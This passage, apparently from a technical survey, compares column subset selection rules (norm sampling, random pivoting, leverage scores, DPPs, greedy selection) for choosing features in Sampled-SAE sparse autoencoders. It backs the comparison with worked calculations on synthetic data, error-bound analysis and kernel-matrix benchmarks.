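The low figure for adaptive randomized pivoting depends on estimating the singular vectors from a sketch, a much smaller matrix made of random combinations of the tokens' rows. The bound is then k + 1 times the energy outside the estimated directions, and that energy can exceed the best rank-k error. Faster algorithms for exact volume sampling exist, but Epperly and colleagues found the available programs brittle.

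Random pivoting is slower than its operation count suggests, because each column can be picked only after the previous projection is finished. Drawing a block of several columns before each projection is faster but allows duplicates again. Accelerated versions add a rejection step within each block, which restores the original selection probabilities.

### What re-measuring adds to norm selection

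The four rules based on norms differ only in whether they draw at random and whether they re-measure the norms after each choice. Two matrices separate the effects of these differences. The first is the four-column matrix with k = 2. The second has 300 orthogonal features with energy 1.1 each and 30,000 identical features with energy 1 each, which are orthogonal to the first 300. The method may keep 300 features from this second matrix.

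| Rule | Random draws | Re-measured norms | Error on the first matrix | Error on the second matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-norm selection | No | No | 51 | 30,000 |
| Column-pivoted QR | No | Yes | 1 | 30,000 |
| Norm sampling | Yes | No | 41.3 | 326 |
| Random pivoting | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | 1.1 |
| Best possible for the rank | | | 1 | 1.1 |

The errors for the random rules are expected values. Column-pivoted QR, which re-measures the norms after each pick without random sampling, avoids the duplicates in the first matrix. In the second, it fills all 300 places with isolated features and misses the large group. Norm sampling finds the group but keeps drawing copies from it. Random pivoting takes one copy, which reduces the re-measured norm of every copy in the group to zero, and uses the other 299 picks on isolated features.

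Sampled-SAE already computes the column norms and sorts them once. To use random pivoting instead, it would draw one feature with probability proportional to its column's squared norm, project that column out of the others, and repeat with the updated norms. For a fixed matrix, sorting by norm has no useful error bound, while random pivoting has an expected error within a factor of 1 + ε of the best rank-r error, given enough picks. For a pool of 300 features, the extra computation per batch would be about 39% of an encoder pass.

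Sampled-SAE's pre-activations are linear functions of 768 inputs, so random pivoting could pick at most 768 features for the pool. By then every remaining column has a residual norm of zero, and the method cannot choose another. The largest pool in Oozeer and colleagues' experiments had 6,000 features.

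## Calculation: which rare features each rule keeps

The small matrices so far were built to make particular rules fail. The synthetic dataset that Oozeer and colleagues built for Sampled-SAE is a more neutral test because it varies firing frequency and strength separately. Their Sampled-SAE runs on it have not trained well so far, but comparing selection rules requires only the dataset's true activations. The probabilities and errors below are new calculations from the paper's published settings.

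### The four groups

The dataset has 10,000 samples, which stand in for tokens, and 1,024 features in a 256-dimensional space. Each feature fires at random, independently of the others. When a feature fires, its activation is drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian whose standard deviation is the feature's strength. The mean squared activation is therefore the strength squared, so the energy formula applies unchanged.

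Suppose each rule may keep 237 features, the size of the frequent, strong group. This is close to the pool of 240 that Sampled-SAE uses when K = 60 and l = 4.

| Group | Features | Energy per token | Group's share of energy | Rank-237 leverage | Ridge leverage | Full leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent strong (20%, 1.0) | 237 | 0.2 | 86.5% | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Rare strong (2%, 1.0) | 265 | 0.02 | 9.7% | 0 | 0.39 | 1 |
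| Frequent weak (20%, 0.2) | 234 | 0.008 | 3.4% | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Rare weak (2%, 0.2) | 288 | 0.0008 | 0.4% | 0 | 0.025 | 1 |

The leverage score calculation assumes that the columns are orthogonal. Positive and negative activations cancel, so the inner product of any two columns is zero on average. In 10,000 samples the cancellation is imperfect, and 237 columns would reproduce about 2.4% of any other column by chance. Under the orthogonality assumption, the best rank-237 error is the energy of the three lower groups, which is 7.40 per token out of a total of 54.80. Dividing 7.40 by 237 gives λ = 0.031.

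The published settings aren't quite consistent. The frequencies in the table imply about 105 active features per sample, but Oozeer and colleagues report 61.5. The strengths look right, because the reported mean absolute activations of about 0.80 and 0.16 match Gaussians with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.2. The frequencies are more doubtful. If the rare features fire on 2% of samples, the frequent ones would have to fire on about 10.7% to give the reported total. That would roughly halve the energy of both frequent groups but wouldn't change the order of the four groups.

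The dataset also has unusually many frequent features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 paper, defines a dense feature as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. By that definition, 46% of the features in this dictionary are dense.

### What each rule keeps

Top-norm selection keeps the entire frequent, strong group and nothing else. Column-pivoted QR, adaptive randomized pivoting, Osinsky's method and ranking by rank-k leverage all give the same result. With a larger budget, top-norm selection would add the rare, strong features next and then the frequent, weak ones. It would add its first rare, weak feature only after keeping 736 others.

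This order rarely changes from batch to batch. In 4,096 samples, the measured energy of a rare, strong feature typically varies by about 19% around its mean of 0.02, and that of a frequent, weak feature by about 6% around its mean of 0.008.

Every random rule gives each group some chance of being picked, except rank-k leverage sampling, which draws only from the top group. The next table shows the chance of keeping any particular feature with 237 draws or picks.

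| Rule | Frequent strong | Rare strong | Frequent weak | Rare weak | Expected error, share of total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-norm selection | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5% |
| Random pivoting | 78% | 14% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 31% |
| Volume sampling | 70% | 19% | 8.4% | 0.9% | 38% |
| Draws by rank-k leverage | 63% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| Norm sampling | 58% | 8.3% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 49% |
| Draws by ridge leverage | 43% | 22% | 12% | 1.6% | 60% |
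| Draws by full leverage | 21% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 79% |

On a single draw, norm sampling is 250 times as likely to pick a given frequent, strong feature as a given rare, weak one. For ridge leverage, the ratio is about 35 to 1. The table shows smaller ratios because repeated draws of a frequent, strong feature add nothing. Of 288 rare, weak features, norm sampling keeps one on average, random pivoting fewer than two, volume sampling between two and three, and ridge leverage between four and five. Full leverage keeps about 60, but only because it ignores energy, and it also loses four-fifths of the frequent, strong group.

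Because the columns are orthogonal, top-norm selection has the lowest error, and a random rule adds error each time it picks a weaker feature in place of a stronger one. Except for rank-k leverage sampling, the rules that keep more rare, weak features than norm sampling do so by spreading their choices more widely or by avoiding repeats. Random pivoting improves on norm sampling for all four groups because it avoids repeats.

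Entropy, the other score in Sampled-SAE, ignores strength, so both frequent groups get nearly the same score. Ranking by entropy would keep about half of each frequent group and no rare features, with an error of about 55%. It is the only ranking considered here that would put frequent, weak features ahead of rare, strong ones.

### DPPs without repulsion

The ridge column of the first table also gives the inclusion probabilities of the DPP with L = ZᵀZ/λ. The expected size of the subset is the sum of these probabilities (Dereziński and Mahoney, 2020, *Determinantal Point Processes in Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*). For this dictionary the sum is 363, well above the budget of 237.

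Barthelmé, Amblard and Tremblay (2018) show in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Fixed-size and Varying-size Determinantal Point Processes* that when L is diagonal, as it is for orthogonal columns, a DPP selects each feature independently with its own probability. Repulsion, the main advantage of a DPP over independent sampling, disappears because the features have no similarity to one another.

We can approximate volume sampling, which keeps a fixed number of columns, by replacing λ with the threshold at which the DPP keeps that number on average. The inclusion probabilities of the two methods are almost equal when the set of items is large. To keep 237 features here, the threshold must rise from 0.031 to 0.087. The chance of keeping a rare, weak feature then falls from 2.5% to 0.9%, and the ratio between the top and bottom groups' chances rises from 35 to about 77. A DPP with the usual λ therefore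 seems better at keeping rare features than volume sampling, partly because it keeps about 50% more features overall.

### The frequency at which a feature has even odds

The ridge score of an isolated feature depends on its frequency p and strength s through the energy ps²:

ridge score = ps² / (ps² + λ).

The score is one half when ps² equals λ, so a feature has even odds of inclusion in the DPP at the frequency

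p = λ/s².

With λ = 0.031, this even-odds frequency is about 3% for features of strength 1.0 and 78% for features of strength 0.2. The rare, strong features fire on 2% of samples, so they fall just short of even odds. They would need a strength of 1.25 to reach even odds, and a feature that fires on 0.1% of samples would need 5.6. A feature weaker than √λ (about 0.18) cannot reach even odds even if it fires on every sample.

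The threshold depends heavily on the target rank k, because λ is the best rank-k error divided by k.

| Target rank k | λ per token | Even-odds frequency at strength 1.0 | Even-odds frequency at strength 0.2 | Frequent strong to rare weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.713 | 71% | None | 195 to 1 |
| 237 | 0.031 | 3.1% | 78% | 35 to 1 |
| 502 | 0.0042 | 0.4% | 10.5% | 6 to 1 |

At k = 60, even the frequent, strong features have energies well below λ, so the ridge scores are nearly proportional to energy. Switching from norm sampling to ridge leverage would change little. A researcher who wants ridge leverage to protect rare features has to choose a large k and accept a large selection.

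A long tail of rare features raises λ further. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a 2026 paper, describes a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features whose firing frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, so a few fire often and most fire rarely. As a simplification, suppose all features are equally strong and isolated, and the i-th most frequent fires 1/i times as often as the first. For k = 237, λ is then about the energy of the 56th feature. About 180 of the 237 most frequent features have less than even odds of being kept, because the thousands of rarer features have so much total energy.

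When ps² is far below λ, the ridge score is about ps²/λ, which is proportional to energy, as in norm sampling. At k = 237, a feature of strength 1.0 has a 3.1% chance of inclusion if it fires on 0.1% of samples, and a 0.32% chance if it fires on 0.01%. Cohen and colleagues intended λ to have this effect, and say that adding it "washes out" small singular directions.

The ratio therefore falls from 250:1 to 35:1 almost entirely because ridge leverage limits the scores of the most energetic features. A frequent, strong feature has energy 6.4λ, but its score cannot exceed 1. Ridge leverage barely changes the relative odds among the least energetic features.

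### Losses too small for the error bounds

A single rare, weak feature has an energy of 0.0008 per token, or about 0.0015% of the total. An error bound can rule out the loss of this feature only if the bound allows less error than that.

For norm sampling, setting the additive term (k/s times the total energy, for s draws) equal to the energy of one rare, weak feature gives

s = 237 × 54.80/0.0008 ≈ 16 million draws,

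from a dictionary of 1,024 features. The bound is very loose in this case, since norm sampling would pick the feature once in every 68,500 draws on average. But even 68,500 draws are far more than anyone would make to choose 237 features. To reduce the additive term to the energy of the entire rare, weak group would take about 56,000 draws.

Re-measuring the norms helps with the additive term but leaves another problem. Deshpande and colleagues prove a bound for drawing in rounds, with at least k/ε draws in each round and new norms for what the earlier rounds have not explained. After t rounds, the expected error is at most

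(best rank-k error)/(1 − ε) + εᵗ · (total energy).

With ε = 0.5, each round has 474 draws. The additive term falls below the energy of one rare, weak feature after 17 rounds, or about 8,000 draws in total instead of 16 million. However, the first term still allows an error of 14.8 per token, which is 18,500 times the feature's energy.

Relative bounds have the same limitation because they compare a selection's error with the best rank-k error. At k = 237, that best error is the combined energy of all 787 features outside the frequent, strong group, so a selection can drop every one of them and still satisfy the bound, however small ε is. Top-norm selection does this, achieving the best possible error while losing 77% of the dictionary.

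Raising the target rank doesn't solve the problem until the selection includes every feature. At rank 1,023, the lowest possible error is the energy of one rare, weak feature, so the bound still allows the selection to miss any one such feature. The allowed error falls to zero only at rank 1,024.

The spectral guarantee for ridge sampling comes closest to protecting individual features. It limits the loss on any feature to ελ, so it can protect a rare, weak feature if ε is below 0.026. The number of draws grows as k log(k/δ)/ε². At that ε, with a failure probability δ of 0.1, the formula gives 2.8 million draws, times a constant that is unspecified in the theorem. For a rare, strong feature, ε can be as large as 0.64, but the formula still gives about 4,500 draws, more than four times the number of features in the dictionary.

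These calculations show that a small projection error is no evidence that a particular low-energy feature has been kept. They don't show that the rules must lose rare features, because a random rule may keep some by chance, and a high-energy rare feature can rank highly under any rule based on norm.

### Non-negative and correlated activations

Real SAE activations are non-negative, so they can't cancel as the Gaussian activations do, and the columns of any two features that fire together overlap. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that some overlap is unavoidable when a fixed number of features, K, is active on every input, because each input then has K(K − 1) ordered pairs of active features. For K = 60 that is 3,540 pairs, but a dictionary of 65,536 features has 4.3 billion ordered pairs, so the average pair fires together on fewer than one token in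 a million. Overlap matters for selection only when it is concentrated in particular features.

Taking the absolute value of every activation in the four-group dataset isolates the effect of non-negativity. The energies stay the same and the features still fire independently, but a new strong direction appears in which all the features rise together. Its energy is 6.5 per token, which is 12% of the total and 33 times the energy of a single frequent, strong feature.

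Top-norm selection still keeps the frequent, strong group, and the kept columns can now reproduce part of the others. The sum of 237 frequent columns is roughly constant across samples, so it can approximate another feature's average level. But a constant fits a sparse feature badly, because the feature is mostly zeros with occasional large values. The kept columns reproduce a fraction of about 0.62p of the energy of a feature with frequency p, which is 12% for the frequent, weak features and only 1.2% for the rare ones. The projection error falls from 7.40 to 7.10 and is still almost exactly the lowest possible. Treating rare features as orthogonal to the rest is therefore a good approximation as long as they fire independently.

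Features in a language model don't fire independently, and newer synthetic data is meant to reflect this. In *SynthSAEBench*, a 2026 benchmark, features have non-negative activations and fire in correlated ways, and each has its own firing frequency and distribution of strengths. The benchmark can also arrange features in hierarchies, such as a general concept with more specific ones below it.

Keeping a parent feature preserves little of a rare feature beneath it in a hierarchy. Suppose a feature fires on 2% of tokens, always together with a parent feature that fires on 20%, and that both fire at constant strength. Projecting the rare feature's column onto the parent's column recovers 10% of its energy. A rule that keeps the parent but drops the rare feature loses the other 90%, which distinguishes the specific concept from the general one.

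Larger groups of features that fire together can change the results more. Suppose that 40 of the rare, weak features always fire on the same tokens in the same proportions. Their shared direction has an energy of 0.032, just above λ, so the DPP at that threshold keeps one of the 40 about half the time, compared with 2.5% of the time for an isolated feature. But the chance of keeping any particular one of the 40 falls to 1.3%, because the DPP keeps at most one of them. This works well if the 40 features have the same meaning, but not if a researcher needs a specific label among them.

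If all 288 rare, weak features fired together in this way, their shared direction would have an energy of 0.23, more than any frequent, strong feature. The best selection of 237 would then include one of them. Top-norm selection would still keep none, since each of their columns has an energy of only 0.0008.

A researcher can check whether a real code matrix has much of this structure by calculating its effective rank. *From Flat to Hierarchical*, a 2025 paper on sparse autoencoders, defines this as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ, rescaled to sum to 1. Unequal column energies lower the effective rank even when the columns are orthogonal, so the useful comparison is with the value calculated from the column energies alone. For the four-group dataset, that value is 391. Making the activations non-negative lowers the effective rank to about 283, a gap caused by a single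 shared direction. A much larger gap in a trained dictionary would mean that many features fire together, and the probabilities for isolated features would then poorly predict what each rule keeps.

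## Whether a matrix error bound protects interpretable features

In the four-group dataset, the selection with the lowest possible projection error dropped 77% of the features, all of them low in energy. Projection error can also be small when strong, frequent features are lost, because projection can approximate the dropped columns from the kept ones in ways that an autoencoder does not allow. Some related formulations are closer to an autoencoder, but their guarantees are weaker or need stronger assumptions.

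### More features than dimensions

A feature's pre-activations are a linear function of the model's activations, so in a 768-dimensional model the matrix of pre-activations has rank at most 768, or 769 if the encoder adds a bias, as in Oozeer and colleagues' equations. Any 769 linearly independent columns span all the others, so selecting them gives zero projection error, even though it leaves out 64,767 of 65,536 features.

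The choice of columns hardly matters, because a random set of 769 features will usually be independent, and so will many sets of features that never fire. Every pool in Sampled-SAE with l of 13 or more has at least 780 features, so at those sizes a projection error computed from pre-activations would rarely distinguish between scoring rules.

Suppose one feature detects French text and another detects legal text, and each property occurs on 10% of tokens, independently of the other. Each feature's pre-activation is 0.25 when its property is present and −0.75 when it is absent. A third feature detects French legal text, and its pre-activation is the sum of the other two: 0.5 when both properties are present, −0.5 when one is, and −1.5 when neither is. Keeping only the first two columns reproduces the third exactly, so the error is zero even though the selection drops the feature that detects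 French legal text.

Once the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, the third column is no longer the sum of the other two. It is 0.5 on the 1% of tokens that are both French and legal, and zero elsewhere. The best combination of the first two columns recovers only 18% of the third column's energy. An error bound for the code matrix Z is therefore more informative than one for the pre-activations. But some set of 4,096 features, or 6% of the dictionary, always reproduces every code in a batch of 4,096 tokens.

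### What recombination does to a feature

Column subset selection can rebuild a dropped column using all the kept columns, with positive or negative weights. In an autoencoder, this mixes parts of the dropped features' decoder vectors into the kept features' decoder vectors.

In the French example, the weights that minimise the squared error are 0.18 for each kept column. The decoder vector for "French" therefore gains 0.18 times the vector for "French legal text". On French text with no legal content, the reconstruction contains the French legal direction at a strength of 0.045, where the correct value is zero. On French legal text, it contains that direction at a strength of 0.09 instead of 0.5. The reconstruction no longer separates the specific concept from the general one, and the label "French" describes its new decoder vector less accurately.

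### Choosing features to rebuild activations

The matrix theory also has a different target. It approximates the codes, while an autoencoder's training loss measures how well it rebuilds the model's activations. *Generalized column subset selection* closes this gap by using two matrices. It chooses k columns of one matrix, A, and collects them in C, so as to capture as much as possible of another matrix, B:

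maximise ‖CC⁺B‖².

If A is the code matrix and B contains the activations with the offset b subtracted, then C⁺B is a new decoder with one vector per kept feature. The problem is then to choose k features and refit the decoder by least squares, which reasonably describes pruning a dictionary and then retraining only its decoder.

Ordozgoiti and colleagues explain that rank-k leverage scores don't work here because the strongest singular directions of A may be of little use for rebuilding B. They propose leverage scores for any chosen set of singular directions. Their algorithm picks directions that capture a fraction 1 − δ of B's energy, then keeps the columns with the highest scores in those directions until the scores add up to nearly the number of directions. The kept columns capture at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ) of B's energy.

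The number of columns the algorithm must keep depends on how weak the chosen directions are. The total score can fall short of its maximum by at most ε²σ_μ²/(8σ_ω²), where σ_μ is the smallest chosen singular value and σ_ω is the largest one skipped. If σ_μ is a tenth of σ_ω and ε is 0.1, the permitted shortfall is about 0.00001, so the algorithm may have to keep nearly every column that has any component in those directions.

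A greedy method instead adds whichever column captures the most additional energy. Altschuler, Bhaskara and colleagues (2016), in *Greedy Column Subset Selection*, prove that it captures at least 1 − ε times as much energy as the best k columns if it may keep

16k/(εσ)

columns. Here σ is the smallest squared singular value of the best k columns, after rescaling each to length 1. It is small when the best columns nearly overlap.

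They also describe a matrix on which greedy selection does badly. Let e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on be orthogonal unit vectors, with e₀ as the target. The available columns are e₁, θe₀ + e₁, and a long series of columns 2θe₀ + eⱼ for j ≥ 2. With θ = 0.1, the first two columns together reproduce the target exactly, because ten times their difference is e₀. Separately, they capture 0% and 1% of it, while each column in the series captures 3.8%, so greedy selection keeps choosing from the series. It needs 225 columns to capture 90% of the target, and the theorem allows about 64,000.

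The two useful columns differ only in a weak direction of the matrix. Ordozgoiti and colleagues tested their scores on an 11-column version and found that, for small θ, the weakest singular direction identifies the right pair. On real datasets, greedy selection captured more energy than their method, but their method was faster for large selections.

These theorems bound the energy captured, so they limit the error only to within a share of the total energy, as additive guarantees do. Altschuler and colleagues note that proving the error is within a constant factor of the optimum may be harder for matrices close to low rank.

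### Sparse codes and fixed directions

Krause and Cevher (2010), in *Submodular Dictionary Selection for Sparse Representation*, study a problem that resembles an autoencoder more closely. They start with a large set of candidate vectors of length 1 and select a dictionary D of at most n of them. Each signal may use at most k vectors from D. For a dictionary of features, the candidates are the decoder vectors and the signals are the activation vectors, rescaled to length at most 1. The objective is

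F(D) = the average, over signals, of the squared norm that the best k vectors in D explain.

The candidate vectors are fixed, and each signal has its own sparse code. This setup still differs from an autoencoder in two ways. The coefficients may be negative, and the objective assumes each signal gets the best possible k vectors instead of those a trained encoder picks.

The proofs rely on diminishing returns. A function of a set is *submodular* if adding an item to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set inside the first. For functions of this kind that never decrease, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value. F has this property if the candidates are orthogonal. Otherwise, Krause and Cevher bound the deviation using the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two candidates. The better of their two guarantees is

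F(selected) ≥ 0.63 · F(best) − 1.63kμ.

It applies to the SDS-MA algorithm, which treats the candidates as orthogonal and scores each signal by its k largest squared inner products with them. A TopK autoencoder would choose features in much the same way if its encoder and decoder vectors were equal.

The guarantee is useless at the scale of Sampled-SAE. Because F can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if 1.63kμ is below 0.63. Among 65,536 unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the average squared cosine between different vectors is at least 0.0013, so μ is at least 0.036. With k = 60, 1.63kμ is at least 3.5. Even if the dictionary's vectors were spread as evenly as possible, the bound could be informative only for k of 10 or less.

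Das and Kempe replaced the subtracted term with a factor. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, prove that SDS-MA achieves at least

0.63 · λ_min/λ_max

of the best possible value, where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the table of inner products for any k candidates. Suppose one pair of candidates has a cosine of 0.5 and all the others are orthogonal. Krause and Cevher's bound is then empty, while the new one guarantees 0.63 × 0.5/1.5 = 21%. But if the pair has a cosine of 0.98, the guarantee drops to 0.6%, so near-duplicate features still ruin it.

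Das and Kempe argue that bounds based on the eigenvalues are too pessimistic. They introduce the *submodularity ratio* γ, which is the worst-case ratio of the sum of the gains from adding several items separately to the gain from adding them together. In the example with target e₀, the separate gains are 0% and 1% and the joint gain is 100%, so γ is at most 0.01. When γ is 1 or more, the function is submodular. For a single target, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^−γ of the best value, which is 39% for γ = 0.5. In their experiments, γ was often much larger than the smallest eigenvalue, which helps explain why greedy methods do well on highly correlated data.

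Practical results can be far better than any of these bounds. Krause and Cevher hid a 64-vector dictionary among 245 candidates with a coherence of 0.5 and generated 100 signals from it, each using five vectors. Their other algorithm, SDS-OMP, which accounts for overlap, recovered the hidden dictionary exactly in all 50 trials. Its theorem guarantees only a negative score, because the error term subtracts about 960 from a score whose maximum is 1.

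| Formulation | What the kept features rebuild | Decoder vectors | Features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column subset selection | Codes | Refitted | All kept features that fire |
| Generalized column subset selection | Activations | Refitted | All kept features that fire |
| Dictionary selection | Activations | Fixed | The best k, with either sign |
| Trained BatchTopK autoencoder | Activations | Fixed after training | K on average, chosen by the encoder |

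### Rare concepts and average error

All three selection problems add up or average the error over tokens, so a rare feature has little influence on the result. Suppose every token activates 60 features at strength 1, and all decoder vectors are orthogonal. Another feature fires at strength 5 on one token in a million. It contributes 0.000025 to an average energy of 60 per token, or 0.00004%. But on the tokens where it fires, it accounts for 25 of the 85 units of energy, or 29%. Removing this feature barely changes the average error, even though it removes the concept everywhere it occurs.

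Scoring features batch by batch, as Sampled-SAE does, partly offsets this. The rare feature fires in about one of every 244 batches of 4,096 tokens. If the score ignores negative pre-activations, the feature's energy in that batch is 25, the same as a strength-1 feature that fires 25 times. It may therefore enter the pool for the batch in which it fires, although with 65,536 competing features this is far from certain.

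### Guarantees for groups of tokens

A more direct remedy is to divide the tokens into groups and limit the error in the worst one. Matakos, Ordozgoiti and Thejaswi (2023), in *Fair Column Subset Selection*, do this for two groups of rows, such as the records of men and women in a medical dataset. They divide each group's error by the best rank-k error for that group, and choose k columns to minimise the larger of the two ratios.

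Features a, b and c from the first section show the effect. Features a and b are frequent and nearly always fire together, while c fires alone on 2% of tokens. If we split the tokens by whether c fires, keeping a and b loses all the energy in the tokens where it does, while keeping a and c loses none of that energy and only 2% of the energy in the remaining tokens.

Protection for groups has several costs:

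- **More columns.** If the two groups use entirely separate features, a bounded ratio for both can require 2k columns. With g such groups, it can require gk.
- **Harder computation.** With one group, finding the fewest columns whose rank-k leverage scores reach a given total only requires sorting. With two groups, Matakos and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard. Their algorithm needs at most about 1.5 times the minimum.
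- **Large selections in practice.** For k = 10, guaranteeing each group a squared error of at most twice its best took 89 of 104 columns in a dataset on communities and 53 of 63 in one on credit.
- **Separate decoders.** The error for each group assumes that its coefficients are fitted to that group alone, whereas an autoencoder has one decoder for all tokens.

Choosing fairly may increase overall error only slightly. Matakos and colleagues searched every possible selection on three small datasets and usually found no significant difference in overall error between the fair and ordinary choices. An exception was a heart-disease dataset with k = 5.

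Theory for more than two groups is much weaker. *On Socially Fair Low-Rank Approximation and Column Subset Selection* (Song, Vakilian and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for any number of groups that keeps on the order of k log k columns. Its worst-group error is within a factor of order k · log log k · log d of the best possible, where d is the number of columns. For k = 60 and 65,536 features, that factor is about 900 times an unspecified constant. The paper also proves that a related problem, finding the fairest rank-k approximation without having to use actual columns, is NP-hard to solve within any constant factor.

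A separate group for every feature would protect every concept but defeat the purpose of selection. If the features never fire together, each group needs its own feature, so the method has to keep the whole dictionary. Group guarantees therefore suit a user who can name a short list of important contexts in advance.

### Where a reconstruction bound is enough

Some uses of a dictionary need only accurate reconstructions. Examples include compressing stored activations and replacing a layer's activations with reconstructions while preserving the model's average performance. For these uses, a bound on the projection error limits the relevant error, and losing a feature that can be reconstructed from the others is harmless.

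The bound can also show a user which features are at risk. Dropping an isolated feature turns all its energy into error, so a selection with a measured error of 0.001 per token must include every isolated feature with more energy than that. An isolated feature of strength 5 exceeds this threshold if it fires on more than one token in 25,000. The user has to check rarer features individually, which is easy for a finished selection because the projection gives the unexplained energy of every column.

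A user who needs particular features can select them first, project them out of the matrix, and run random pivoting on the remainder. Projection never increases a singular value, so the best rank-r error of the remainder is at most that of the original matrix, and the earlier bound still holds for the same number of additional picks. The only drawback is that the required features take up places in the selection.

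### What a theorem about features would have to assume

To get from reconstruction error to concepts, a theorem needs assumptions about the dictionary and the text. One useful condition is the *lower restricted isometry property*, which prevents small groups of decoder vectors from cancelling each other. In the notation used here, it requires ‖vD‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every code v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where γ is now a constant between 0 and 1. It leads to a short argument, which is a derivation and not a published theorem:

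1. Suppose an activation vector, after subtracting the offset, equals zD exactly, where z has at most K nonzero entries and feature j has activation zⱼ.
2. Let u be any other code with at most K nonzero entries that doesn't use feature j. The difference z − u has at most 2K nonzero entries, and one of them is zⱼ.
3. The error on that token is therefore at least γ‖z − u‖, which is at least γzⱼ.
4. Averaged over all tokens, dropping feature j costs a squared error of at least γ² times its energy per token.

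This bound holds however the remaining features are reassigned. A selection with an average error below γ²ps² must have kept a feature with frequency p and strength s. If the error is below γs on every token, the feature must be active on every token where it fires at strength s or more, whatever its frequency.

The bound gives weaker protection when γ is small. Two decoder vectors with a cosine of 0.98 limit γ to 0.14, which raises the energy a feature needs for protection by a factor of 50. If the vector for "French legal text" is an exact linear combination of those for "French" and "legal", γ is zero, and a selection can lose the specific label without any reconstruction error.

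Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the same property in a theorem about learning a dictionary from scratch. They assume that the model's activations are sparse, non-negative combinations of fixed "atomic" features, that no feature always accompanies another, and that activation strengths are spread over a fixed range. Under these assumptions, a dictionary of size m whose error is within a constant factor of the best recovers every atomic feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. The condition depends on frequency instead of energy because the assumption about strengths rules out features that are rare but extremely strong.

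The theorem still does not protect the rarest features. If frequencies fall as 1/i², it guarantees recovery of about √m atoms from a dictionary of size m, up to a constant factor. For a dictionary of 65,536 atoms, √m is 256. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations and expect that stronger theorems are possible. They also extend the result to hierarchies in which a specific feature always appears with its parent.

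Other theorems rest on different assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes no probability distribution, but it limits the number of features per input and requires at least as many data points as features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when inputs are so sparse that almost all of them contain at most one feature. When inputs are less sparse, features can shrink or vanish.

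Low average error alone doesn't determine which features activate. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any sufficiently regular encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. To show that two training runs must find nearly the same features, they assume low error on almost every input, limited overlap between active features, and enough variety in which features occur together.

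In their experiments on Pythia-160M, the most accurate kind of autoencoder was also not the most stable. They trained several kinds more than once and compared the features active on the same tokens. The kind with the lowest reconstruction error, 0.148, had 38% overlap between runs, counting shared active features as a fraction of those active in either run. Another kind had a higher error of 0.177 but 63% overlap.

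## Numerical comparisons of the selection rules on other matrices

Error bounds have to hold for the worst possible matrix, so they can be a poor guide to how the rules rank on ordinary data. Several groups have compared the rules on real datasets and on matrices from scientific computing. Random pivoting was reliably good in these tests. The results for norm sampling and column-pivoted QR depended heavily on how quickly the matrix's singular values fall.

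### Norm sampling on twenty kernel matrices

Epperly and colleagues compared five rules on 20 kernel matrices, which record how similar every pair of data points is. The similarity here is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. A kernel matrix equals ZᵀZ for some matrix Z with one column per data point, so choosing data points means choosing columns of Z. Each dataset had 10,000 points, and each rule chose 1,000 of them.

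Every point has a similarity of 1 with itself, so all columns of Z have length 1. Norm sampling therefore picks each column with equal probability, and the survey's results for uniform sampling also apply to it, except that norm sampling can draw the same column more than once.

The table shows six of the 20 datasets. The last five columns give each rule's projection error as a multiple of the best rank-1,000 error, calculated from the survey's medians over ten runs. The "Greedy" rule adds the column that lowers the error most at each step.

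| Dataset | Best error, share of total | Norm sampling | Ridge leverage | Column-pivoted QR | Random pivoting | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5.8% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| creditcard | 1.3% | 3.7 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| ACSIncome | 0.13% | 7.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| covtype.binary | 0.03% | 35 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| cod-rna | 0.0001% | 480 | 15 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
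| COMET_MC_SAMPLE | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ % | 1 billion | 41,000 | 32 | 9.9 | No result |

Random pivoting beat norm sampling, ridge leverage sampling and column-pivoted QR on all 20 matrices. Its advantage over norm sampling was small on the 11 matrices where the best approximation had an error above 0.4%. On these, the error of norm sampling was between 1% and 59% higher than that of random pivoting. It was 95 times as high on cod-rna and about 100 million times as high on COMET_MC_SAMPLE.

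A likely reason is that norm sampling keeps drawing near-duplicate points from crowded parts of the data. When 1,000 directions can fit a matrix almost perfectly, the few points it misses account for nearly all of the error. *Robust Blockwise Random Pivoting* (2023) describes a matrix on which norm sampling needs far more columns than the target rank, and argues that recomputing the norms after each choice fixes this.

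Column-pivoted QR also recomputes the norms after each pick, but it did worse than uniform sampling on the 11 matrices with a best error above 0.4%, and only on those. This is probably because it tends to pick isolated columns. When all columns start with the same length, the column with the largest remaining norm is the one least like those already chosen, which is often an outlier. Random pivoting also favours such columns, but it picks many from the bulk of the data.

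The greedy rule had the lowest error on all 19 matrices where it ran successfully, although random pivoting was never more than 1.5 times worse. Epperly and colleagues recommend greedy selection when its scores take little computation and random pivoting otherwise. They advise against ridge leverage sampling as a general-purpose method for such matrices.

### Keeping a small number of columns

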